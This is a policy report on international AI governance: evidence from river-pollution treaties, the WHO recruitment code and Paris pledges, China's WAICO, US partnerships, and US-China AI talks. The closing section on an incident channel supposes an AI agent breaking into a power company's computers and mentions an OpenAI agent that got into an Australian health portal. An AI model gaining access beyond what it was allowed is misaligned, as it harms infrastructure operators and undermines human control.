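| Average cut by the five joiners | 16% | 16% | 19% |
| Average cut by the other five | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Joiners that kept their promise | – | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Apparent effect (joiners minus others) | – | 12 points | 15 points |
| True effect on joiners | – | 0 points | 3 points |

All members comply with the easy agreement, although it does not reduce pollution, while none comply with the demanding one, which does. A researcher who compared members with non-members would credit the easy agreement with a 12-point cut. Comparing each country with its own past would not correct this error, because all ten countries started at the same level and those that joined improved faster. The researcher would have to find out what the members had planned before joining, or find countries that joined for reasons unrelated to pollution.

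The Bletchley Declaration resembles the easy promise, since Britain and the United States were already setting up safety institutes when they endorsed it.

### Binding and non-binding agreements on rivers

The treaty review did not compare treaties with non-binding texts, so it cannot show whether legal force matters. *Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?* (Köppel and Sprinz, 2019) made that comparison for European rivers that flow from one country into another. Rivers are a hard test for any agreement because the upstream country pays for cleaning the water while much of the benefit goes to its neighbour.

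The study examined 15 binding and 9 non-binding agreements, mainly over the years 1990 to 2007. It measured pollution by biological oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that microbes use in five days while breaking down organic matter, much of it from sewage. A fairly clean river measures 1 to 2 milligrams per litre, and a fairly polluted one more than 5. All measuring stations were within five kilometres of a border.

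Water quality was improving in Europe even on rivers without an agreement, so Köppel and Sprinz compared changes on rivers with an agreement to changes on rivers without one. They also adjusted for river flow, population, income, democracy, trade and European Union membership.

In the main analysis, binding agreements reduced organic pollution by about 26%, with a margin of error from 12% to 38%, assuming the study used natural logarithms. The estimated effect of non-binding agreements was almost exactly zero, with a margin from a 9% reduction to an 11% increase. On these rivers, non-binding agreements were probably much less effective than binding ones.

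Köppel and Sprinz then divided the agreements further, by how precise they were and how much they delegated to outsiders, such as a commission that monitors pollution. Their coefficients imply these changes in pollution compared with rivers that had no agreement:

| Type of agreement | Estimated change in pollution | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding, high precision and delegation | −30% | Yes |
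| Binding, low precision and delegation | −17% | Depends on the method |
| Non-binding, high precision and delegation | −12% | No |
| Non-binding, low precision and delegation | −4% | No |

The Bletchley Declaration belongs in the last row. A vague treaty did only slightly better than a detailed non-binding text. The order of the estimates fits the view that precision and monitoring matter as well as legal force. Conte Grand's *Do Regional Environmental Agreements* likewise found that more specific water treaties had a greater effect on international rivers. But the differences between the rows are uncertain enough that they could be due to chance.

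The top row also depends on a single river system, since every binding agreement in the data with high precision and delegation covered the Danube basin. When Köppel and Sprinz analysed that basin separately, neither of the two types of agreement found there had a clear effect. The simpler comparison of binding and non-binding agreements is more robust, since it gave similar results whether the Danube was included, excluded or analysed alone.

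Selection could still explain some of the difference. A government that has already budgeted for new sewage works can safely accept a legal duty to clean its river, while one with no such plans may prefer a non-binding text. The water would then improve faster under binding agreements even if legal force had no effect. The adjustments for income and democracy remove only part of this problem. When Köppel and Sprinz also adjusted for treatment plants, binding agreements as a group still had a positive effect. The most precise ones appeared harmful, but missing data on plants had removed nearly half of the cases from the analysis. Agreements can also work by leading governments to build plants, so adjusting for plants may hide a real effect.

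Legal force might help because a binding agreement often needs a vote in parliament and becomes part of national law, which courts can then apply to polluters. Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* adds that governments judge others more harshly for breaking a legal commitment than a political one.

Earlier studies of environmental agreements reached different conclusions about whether binding ones are more effective. Köppel and Sprinz cite one study, by Breitmeier, Young and Zürn, that favours binding agreements, and several others that favour non-binding ones or find no advantage for either. In a later study by Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, for example, states complied only slightly better with binding rules, and non-binding agreements did more to solve the underlying problem. Köppel and Sprinz suggest that the conflict may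 arise because most of these researchers measured what governments did, whereas Köppel and Sprinz measured water quality. A government can change its behaviour without making a river much cleaner, so both results could be right.

### The WHO code on recruiting health workers

In May 2010 all 193 members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a voluntary code on hiring doctors and nurses from abroad. It encourages rich countries not to recruit actively in countries that are badly short of health workers, and to help those countries train and keep their staff. Like the Bletchley Declaration, the code addresses a problem that crosses borders and sets no penalty for governments that ignore it. It went further than Bletchley by asking every country to name an authority to report on progress every three years.

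Tam, Edge and Hoffman (2016), in *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*, asked people who recruited, regulated or studied migrant health workers what had changed in the four years since the code's adoption. The 44 respondents came from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, which took in most of these workers. Overall, respondents reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code. Edge and Hoffman had obtained the same answer 11 months after adoption, so three more years had not changed the result.

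The reports to the WHO were also disappointing. In the first round, in 2012, 44% of members had named an authority and only 37 countries, or 19%, said they had taken any steps to carry out the code. The true share may be lower, since nobody checked what governments reported. Meanwhile, the number of doctors trained in sub-Saharan Africa who joined the American workforce grew by 5.4% a year. This does not prove that the code failed, because the number might have grown faster without it.

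The survey is weak evidence on its own. Only about one in nine of the 393 people Tam and colleagues invited responded, and they gave impressions rather than measurements. Some respondents attributed the lack of change to earlier codes. Britain already had one, under which recruitment agencies that broke the rules could lose the right to supply staff to the National Health Service. Countries already doing what the WHO asked had little left to change. The survey also left out poorer countries, where the WHO code might have encouraged better training or pay.

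Tam and colleagues credit the code with drawing attention to the problem, and many countries cited it as a reason to strengthen their health workforce. The AI summits have also drawn attention to AI risk, but they produced a network of institutes and a scientific report as well. Neither has an obvious counterpart in the survey's findings.

### National pledges under the Paris Agreement

The Paris climate agreement of 2015 is a treaty that combines binding and non-binding promises. It obliges countries to submit a new emissions pledge every five years. But each country chooses its own target, and the treaty does not oblige it to reach that target. The pledges are therefore political promises, but their numbers and dates make them much easier to check than the Bletchley Declaration.

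Many countries were late in meeting even the binding part. Dawn's *World on track to dangerous warming, says UN* (2025) reported that only about a third had announced the required target for 2035 by the end of September 2025. Most eventually did, with 127 new pledges covering 154 parties by the end of August 2026, according to The Tribune's *Climate pledges put world off track as emissions set to drop just*. Regular deadlines and public pressure may explain these pledges just as well as the legal duty does.

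In October 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) published its latest Emissions Gap Report, which compares the pledges with what countries are doing and with what the temperature goals require. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives its projections:

- With current policies, the world would warm by 2.8°C by 2100.
- If countries fully carried out their pledges and made similar efforts afterwards, it would warm by 2.6°C.
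- If they also met their long-term targets of net-zero emissions, it would warm by about 2.1°C.

The pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15% between 2025 and 2035. UNEP estimates that the world needs a 45% cut to have an even chance of bringing warming back to 1.5°C by the end of the century, after several decades above that level.

The gap between pledges and policies has narrowed since UNEP's previous report, mostly because the United States left the Paris Agreement. UNEP replaced the American pledge with current American policies in its calculations, so the gap no longer included an American shortfall. Apart from that change, governments made little progress in matching their policies to their pledges. A withdrawal like this would look like better compliance in a statistical study that counted only current members.

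Defenders of the Paris Agreement can point out that projected warming was higher when governments adopted it. Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, a reprinted UNEP press release, gives the projections at that time as 3 to 3.5°C. Emissions have also grown more slowly, by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016 compared with 1.7% between 1990 and 2015 (Carbon Brief, *UNEP*, 2026), though they have not clearly begun to fall.

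It is uncertain how much of this improvement the agreement caused. According to the summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), solar and wind power have grown faster than even optimistic forecasts since 2015, and UNEP sees evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. The agreement may have encouraged some of these policies and investments, but governments also had other reasons for them, such as cleaner air and cheaper electricity. UNEP lowered its warming projection by 0.3°C in 2025, but Dawn attributes 0.1°C of that to changes in method and another 0.1°C to American commitments that President Trump had already vowed to abandon.

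### Whether softer texts attract more members and ambition

In 2000 Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave the best-known defence of "soft law", meaning agreements that are weak in legal force, precision or delegation. A soft agreement requires governments to give up less sovereignty and is easier to negotiate, so more of them may join. It also lets them try out a policy whose results they cannot foresee. Since failure has milder consequences, they can promise more than they would in a treaty.

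A soft agreement could make up for a weaker effect on each member by attracting more members. If a treaty led 20 countries to cut their emissions by 5 percentage points more than they had planned, a soft agreement could match it by leading 100 countries of the same size to cut theirs by 1 point more than planned.

The evidence that non-binding texts attract more members is fairly good. Within days, 89 countries supported the New Delhi declaration on AI, while the Council of Europe's binding convention had 20 signatory countries after two years. But every member state supported the WHO code, and fewer than one in five reported doing anything about it. Hoffman and colleagues' result on small forums also suggests that enlarging the membership can weaken the text.

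The Paris record partly supports the claim about ambition. Governments have promised more than their current policies would deliver, so they have not promised only what they would have done anyway. They have been most ambitious about net-zero targets, many of them for 2050, when today's leaders will have left office. Similarly, in the experiments on pledges, players who expected a review promised more but did not reliably give more.

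The evidence that soft agreements change more behaviour overall is much weaker. It comes mainly from the environmental studies cited by Köppel and Sprinz, whose own results support the opposite conclusion.

Wide membership matters less for AI than for climate, as long as a few countries host nearly all frontier developers. A non-binding agreement would be more useful if it led the United States or China to accept limits that they would refuse in a treaty. The AI summits have not tested this, because none of their declarations contained such limits.

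## What China, the United States and other states want

No AI summit has asked the United States or China to accept a limit on frontier AI, so outsiders have to use the two governments' statements and conduct elsewhere to infer what they would accept. China has offered other countries a new international organisation, and the United States has offered chosen partners a place in a protected supply chain, but neither offer limits frontier AI development.

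### China's proposals

President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, the Chinese government called for AI to remain under human control and for talks at the United Nations about an international body to govern it. The government also said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and it objected to exclusive groups and to technological monopolies that disrupt supply chains, objections clearly aimed at American restrictions on chip sales.

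At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in July 2025, China released an action plan that proposed cooperation on AI infrastructure, open-source models, risk assessment and help for developing countries. It also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai, as Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported.

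Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). By August, WAICO had 38 founding members, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia, but none from the G7 or the EU. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to do so (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Russia's government accepted it later that month. The Russian news site Klerk.ru (*Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*) gives 26 November as the date the agreement enters into force, but this may only be the date the Russian decree took effect.

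WAICO therefore rests on a treaty, unlike the summit declarations, but it is not a strong safety agreement. According to Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on the BRICS group of large developing countries, each member has one vote in a council that seeks consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority (Sytnik, in *Интеллектуальное большинство*). She adds that the organisation deals only with civilian AI and has no compulsory arbitration or permanent, independent body of scientific advisers. Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make different systems work together and support open-source AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). None of these functions would stop a member's companies from training a dangerous model.

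Much of what China offers the members is practical help. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Sytnik also mentions regional centres for applying AI and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Governments without frontier developers may well value this help more than another statement of principles.

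China also says that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, a position that its Foreign Ministry repeated after Xi's September summit with Trump (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Yet WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). This does not strictly contradict China's position, since WAICO's members undertake to follow the UN Charter and the UN secretary-general attended the signing. But China will probably have more influence over an organisation in Shanghai than over a UN body. The agreement does not limit the share of the budget that one donor may provide, so China could pay for most of it.

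### Rules at home and the rejection of a slowdown

Chinese companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithm before offering the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion. Like the rules on unlawful content, these requirements mainly serve to control information. But regulators could also use the assessment to test whether a chatbot helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks before it is released.

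Chinese officials have also begun to write about loss of control. On 14 September 2026 China's standards administration published an updated AI safety framework, drafted under the guidance of the internet regulator. The drafters saw a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement" and wrote that the speed and direction of AI might exceed human control, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The framework appears to be guidance, so it may not bind companies. Xi had said that summer that AI should be "always under human control" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, Daily Sabah reported.

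On the day the framework came out, the Foreign Ministry rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026)). The state newspaper China Daily called the American executives' proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve their country's dominance, but argued in the same editorial that China and the United States should cooperate on dangers neither could manage alone.

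These reactions do not show how China would answer a proposal for an equal slowdown, because Amodei did not make one. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he wanted the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres. Even a Chinese government that was very afraid of AI would have had good reason to reject that package.

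### Concern about risk or a bid for influence

The safety framework is the best public evidence that Chinese officials are really worried. It describes the same danger that Amodei does, and it is meant largely for Chinese developers, whom a diplomatic campaign would not target. The Communist Party also has its own reasons to fear software that nobody controls.

WAICO looks more like a bid for influence. Xi presented it as a response to the call of the Global South, meaning developing countries (Botswana Daily News' *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Sytnik sees it as part of a long effort to spread Chinese technical standards, which would also help Chinese companies sell products. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, places it in a Cold War-like contest between China and the United States to set the world's norms for AI. Xi's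 warning at the time of the launch against "overstretching the national security concept" was a rebuke to American policy, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. If other governments came to share Xi's view, American chip restrictions would be harder to maintain.

These motives are inferred, and they are compatible, since a government can fear uncontrollable AI and also want customers, prestige and chips. In 2023 Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment gave an explanation that does not depend on how worried China is. He said that joining broad discussions lets China learn about new ideas, look responsible and have a chance to shape the rules, while keeping its own options open (South China Morning Post's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*).

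An agreement depends on whether China is worried enough to make sacrifices for it. Statements are weak evidence of that, because a government that only wanted influence would make them too. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer sees a 50% chance that China would make a serious sacrifice to reduce catastrophic risk. If a willing government has a 95% chance of endorsing a declaration and an unwilling one has a 90% chance, an endorsement raises the observer's estimate only from 50% to 51%. Now suppose that a willing government has a 40% chance of blocking the public release of a leading Chinese model because it could help make a pathogen, and an unwilling one has a 10% chance. If China blocked the release, the estimate would rise from 50% to 80%.

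Other informative actions would include:

- letting foreign experts check the safety practices of Chinese frontier developers
- accepting a safety measure without asking for relief from chip restrictions
- giving WAICO independent scientists who could publish findings that embarrass Chinese companies

If WAICO instead spent most of its money on spreading Chinese models, there would be a stronger case that it is a bid for influence. A Chinese demand for chips would be harder to interpret, because a government that sincerely feared AI might still refuse a limit that froze its disadvantage in computing power. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, told WYSO that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to advanced computing.

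Most of what China has done so far required little sacrifice, so it does not settle what China wants. The United States should also be judged by what it has sacrificed. It has restricted its own companies, but partly to keep technology from foreigners.

### The American preference for partners

The Trump administration objects to international authority over AI more than to cooperation. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to bring AI under centralised control and global governance. Trump continued that policy in November 2026, when he attacked "globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen.

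In the same speech, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that required very careful management (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). He did not name them. His call for careful management is consistent with his opposition to global regulation if he wants American officials and companies to do the managing. He was due to discuss AI incidents with Xi later that day, so his position leaves room for agreements between governments that create no new authority.

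On 15 November, four days before the speech, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. All of them take part in Pax Silica, an American initiative from December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. Trump has ordered his government to call AI "Super Intelligence" (Daily Excelsior, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Safeguard AI Supply Chains*), so American officials speak of "SI supply chains" even when they mean ordinary AI.

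The signatories intend to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, energy systems and networks that AI needs (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)). They also plan five working groups. JNS's *US, Israel among 10 countries to sign economic security declaration* lists their subjects:

- policies that favour innovation
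- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- safe harbours and centres for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

The State Department said when announcing the declaration that "no nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone," according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The Bletchley signatories had used much the same reasoning about the dangers of AI. The administration evidently accepts that some AI problems need several countries, at least when the issue is economic security and the United States chooses the countries. The declaration could reduce catastrophic risk a little, since better protection against theft would make it harder to run a stolen model without safeguards. But no working group's stated subject is the testing of frontier models or the pace of development.

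China's Foreign Ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groups and divisions along ideological lines. When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it had said that it did not mean to isolate any country. Yet Sytnik reports that American officials have drafted a warning that countries joining the rival Chinese system could lose their place in Pax Silica. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and then became a founding member of WAICO, so it may be the first country to learn whether the United States will act on that warning.

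### Europe, India and the middle powers

The European Union has leverage over foreign developers because of its market of 450 million people. The AI Act applies to general-purpose models offered in that market, wherever the company trained them. But the EU depends on foreign chips and models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced a €200 billion investment plan for AI at the Paris summit (Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*).

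China and the United States both want the EU as a partner. The Commission has joined Pax Silica on behalf of the whole EU, and China has invited the EU into WAICO, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which cites the Brussels news outlet Rapporteur. In mid-November the American official in charge of Pax Silica expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign the San Francisco Declaration within days. The EU thus seems to be choosing the American supply chain while keeping market rules that the American government dislikes.

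Britain has a smaller market but more experience than most countries in testing frontier models. Its AI Security Institute relies on companies, most of them American, for early access to those models, which is one reason for Britain to stay close to Washington. Britain has still been open to including China. In 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called China's participation at Bletchley a "big success" and "vitally important" to a serious effort.

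India wants access to AI without depending on China or the United States. In Paris its prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for open-source systems. India signed the San Francisco Declaration but has not joined WAICO. Sytnik argues that India has stayed out because it wants to speak for developing countries itself, and that it might join if WAICO gave members a real say. Seven of the eleven BRICS countries have signed the WAICO agreement, while India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. In September BRICS leaders welcomed the annual AI conference in Shanghai but did not mention WAICO, which China had founded there.

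The preference for open models is a serious obstacle to an agreement on biological risk. Countries that cannot afford to train their own models value the freedom to copy and modify open ones, but that same freedom makes dangerous models hard to contain. A ban on releasing the weights of dangerous models would protect these countries from pandemics, but they might see it as a way to keep them dependent on American or Chinese suppliers. They would be more likely to accept a narrow ban if they also got cheap, supervised access to the banned models.

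Canada signed neither the San Francisco Declaration nor the WAICO agreement. Mark Carney, who had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", said at APEC that it was "past time" to develop international frameworks. A middle power has reason to fear that the two leading countries will make the rules without it, or make none. Smaller states can partly protect themselves by keeping ties with both sides. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration and was considering an invitation to WAICO, while Bangladesh chose to be an observer in the Chinese organisation.

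In the following table, the aims come mostly from official statements. The fears and possible offers are inferences from each state's position.

| State or group | Wants | Fears | Could offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | To stay ahead in AI; reliable partners | A Chinese lead; foreign control over its companies | Rules for most frontier developers; access to chips and models |
| China | A leading role in setting rules; advanced chips; AI under human control | Permanent second place; exclusion | Rules for Chinese developers and the models they release publicly |
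| European Union | Safe products; its own AI industry | Dependence on foreign suppliers | Access to its market for companies that pass safety tests |
| United Kingdom | Security; influence on both science and policy | Losing access to American models | Expertise in testing |
| India | Open models; leadership among developing countries | Rules that lock in other countries' lead | A large market; support from other developing countries |
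| Canada | International rules | A deal between the great powers without it | Scientific advice; mediation |
| Developing countries in WAICO | Training and affordable AI | Being left behind | Wider support for common rules; not joining a race |

### Whether to start without China

A safety agreement without China would not bind some of the world's most capable AI developers. According to WYSO, Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. Chinese companies release many of their models publicly, so a dangerous one could reach every country in the agreement. Even Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". An agreement that China helped to write would also be easier to defend in the 38 countries that founded WAICO. China Daily also wrote that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", though it had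 an obvious interest in saying so.

The case for starting without China rests mainly on trust. Governments that test whether a model can help with biological weapons learn how such weapons might be made and where the safeguards fail. They can share this with allies but would hesitate to show it to a military rival. Allies can also start work while the United States and China are still arguing about chips, as the network of safety institutes did. However, China's absence does not guarantee an ambitious agreement, because the other governments may not want one. The leaders of ten countries and the EU named no severe risk in their Seoul declaration, and the San Francisco signatories concentrated on supply chains.

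Starting without China may also make it harder to bring China in later. In November 2023, 45 countries joined an American-led declaration on the military use of AI, but China did not. The South China Morning Post reported that Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought China probably supported many of the declaration's proposals but did not want to join an American-led effort. If he was right, China can turn down rules it agrees with because a rival wrote them. He also thought China was unlikely to accept binding limits on its military AI, so American leadership may not have been the deciding reason.

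The United States would probably react the same way to a Chinese text. Before the APEC meeting, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. China had little to lose by inviting a government that was very unlikely to accept.

Countries can work through different groups on different issues. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that several institutions would share the work of governing AI, and this is already happening. Allies can begin without China on laboratory security, the exchange of sensitive test results and safety laws for their own companies. They need China for any lasting limit on the pace of development or on the public release of dangerous models, so it would be wise to include China in drafting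 it.

China would find it easier to join a safety group that began without it if the members kept the group separate from Pax Silica, which is partly meant to keep technology out of Chinese hands. The members could also base admission on conduct, such as testing frontier models and reporting accidents, so that China would know what it had to do to join. The United States might resist keeping the group separate from Pax Silica, because access to its technology is one of the main things it can offer in return for cooperation.

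## Talks between the United States and China on AI

Any lasting limit on frontier AI would need the consent of both the United States and China. The two governments have held official talks on AI since May 2024. They usually publish separate accounts of what they agreed, and these accounts do not always match.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first formal talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and ended without an agreement. The White House called them candid and constructive and said its delegation raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said its delegation objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and supported the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI.

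Six months later, on 16 November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary included the same point. The Geneva talks were not believed to have covered this subject, and China had long resisted American requests to negotiate on nuclear arms.

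The promise probably required little of either government. The United States had already said in its 2022 review of nuclear policy that it would keep a human "in the loop", and there is no public sign that China planned to let a machine launch its missiles. Outsiders also cannot check the software in a nuclear command system. But the statement could reassure a government that might otherwise automate its own arsenal out of fear that its rival had done so. It resembles a promise in a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the other does too.

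### The summits of 2026

Little further cooperation followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Both sides confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" that would, among other things, keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

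China's Commerce Ministry says Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first session during trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Xi's state visit to Washington followed immediately, and at the end of it both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements of the forum, which are almost identical apart from its name. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese text called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint.

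The American name could cause practical trouble because most specialists use it for systems far beyond human ability, which do not yet exist. A Chinese official who read "SI incidents" in that sense might conclude that there was nothing to report.

The leaders also described their aims differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that AI should always remain under human control (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

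On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account so far of the dialogue's purpose. In a speech in New York, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, but that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Yeni Şafak reported that he had earlier mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as possible topics. China's public summary of the September agreement named none of these subjects. At the New York event, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, said only that joint efforts to improve AI governance were indispensable (etnet's *【ＡＩ】美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026)).

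### Military decisions and the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The Chinese account, reported by Xinhua, did not mention military decisions, but said Xi had told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). No written statement after the talks included the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

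Bessent described two different rules. He said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The first rule would cover a drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish, and the second might not. The governments would also have to decide how much human participation is enough (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved in the decision but may have little control over it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI in order to decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on it.

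The 2024 statement covers one decision and appeared in both governments' accounts. The Shenzhen understanding would restrict far more if both sides kept to it, since both armed forces have reasons to automate conventional warfare. But the public knows of it only from American officials, and China could deny agreeing to anything beyond a general principle.

### After Shenzhen

The two governments had promised another session of the AI dialogue in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, said they had confirmed it for 27 November. Neither government is known to have announced that it took place.

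The silence is some evidence that the AI session did not take place. China's Commerce Ministry publicised the September session within days, and on 25 November it announced that a working group on farm trade had met in Beijing on the 23rd and 24th (News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026)). However, officials may have held the AI session quietly, or the American government may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had already interpreted the White House's wording that way in September.

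It is also unclear whether the incident channel works. The September announcement gave no starting date, as the Greek technology site InfoCom noted. In mid-November, Bessent's remarks still suggested that the governments were setting it up. No warning is publicly known to have been sent through it, though governments might keep a real warning secret.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The known preparations are mostly about trade, because a truce expires on 10 January 2027 and the two countries have not finished a planned round of tariff cuts. Relations have become more tense since Shenzhen. On 25 November the United States announced plans for new tariffs on several trading partners, including 20% on China (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). American agencies then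 warned companies that China could seize their assets under new regulations if they obeyed American sanctions. China accused the United States of double standards, according to Sky News Arabia.

### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an AI agent that a Chinese company is training breaks into the computers of an American power company, much as OpenAI's agent got into the Australian health portal. A useful warning would depend on five arrangements, none of which the two governments have publicly settled:

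| Part | What it has to achieve | What is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic reporting | The company tells its own government | Which incidents companies must report, and how fast |
| Threshold | Officials know when to warn the other country | Which incidents are serious enough |
| Contact | The warning reaches somebody who can act on it | Which offices will staff the channel |
| Protection of secrets | The warning is useful without exposing too much | What to share, and who may see it |
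| Response | Both sides contain the damage and avoid escalation | What each should do after a warning |

Domestic reporting has to come first because a government can only share information about breaches it knows of. Neither the new American state laws nor China's rules on unlawful content clearly cover a breach like this one, so both countries would have to change their rules before the channel could be reliable.

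Experts disagree about the threshold. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the Australian one would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. A low threshold could overwhelm officials with minor reports, but a high one would exclude near misses, which might be the earliest sign that a company had lost control of its models.

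Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the existing safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, who like Chan works at Brookings, suggests sending warnings about nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure quickly to the two leaders. Naming an office does not guarantee that anyone there will respond. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

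Protecting secrets is harder. The power company would want to know which flaw the agent had used and what it had copied, but those details might reveal how capable the Chinese model was. The victim's reply could also show China where American networks are weak. Triolo believes the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects such information. A first message could give only the affected system, the time of the breach and whether the agent is still active, with further details only if the victim needs them.

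The governments also have no shared understanding of how to respond. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute with ties to China's security ministry, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and on levels of response. For example, technical staff could handle a contained breach, but senior officials would have to hold a call if an AI agent was still spreading. Agreeing on the levels in advance would save officials from negotiating them during a crisis.

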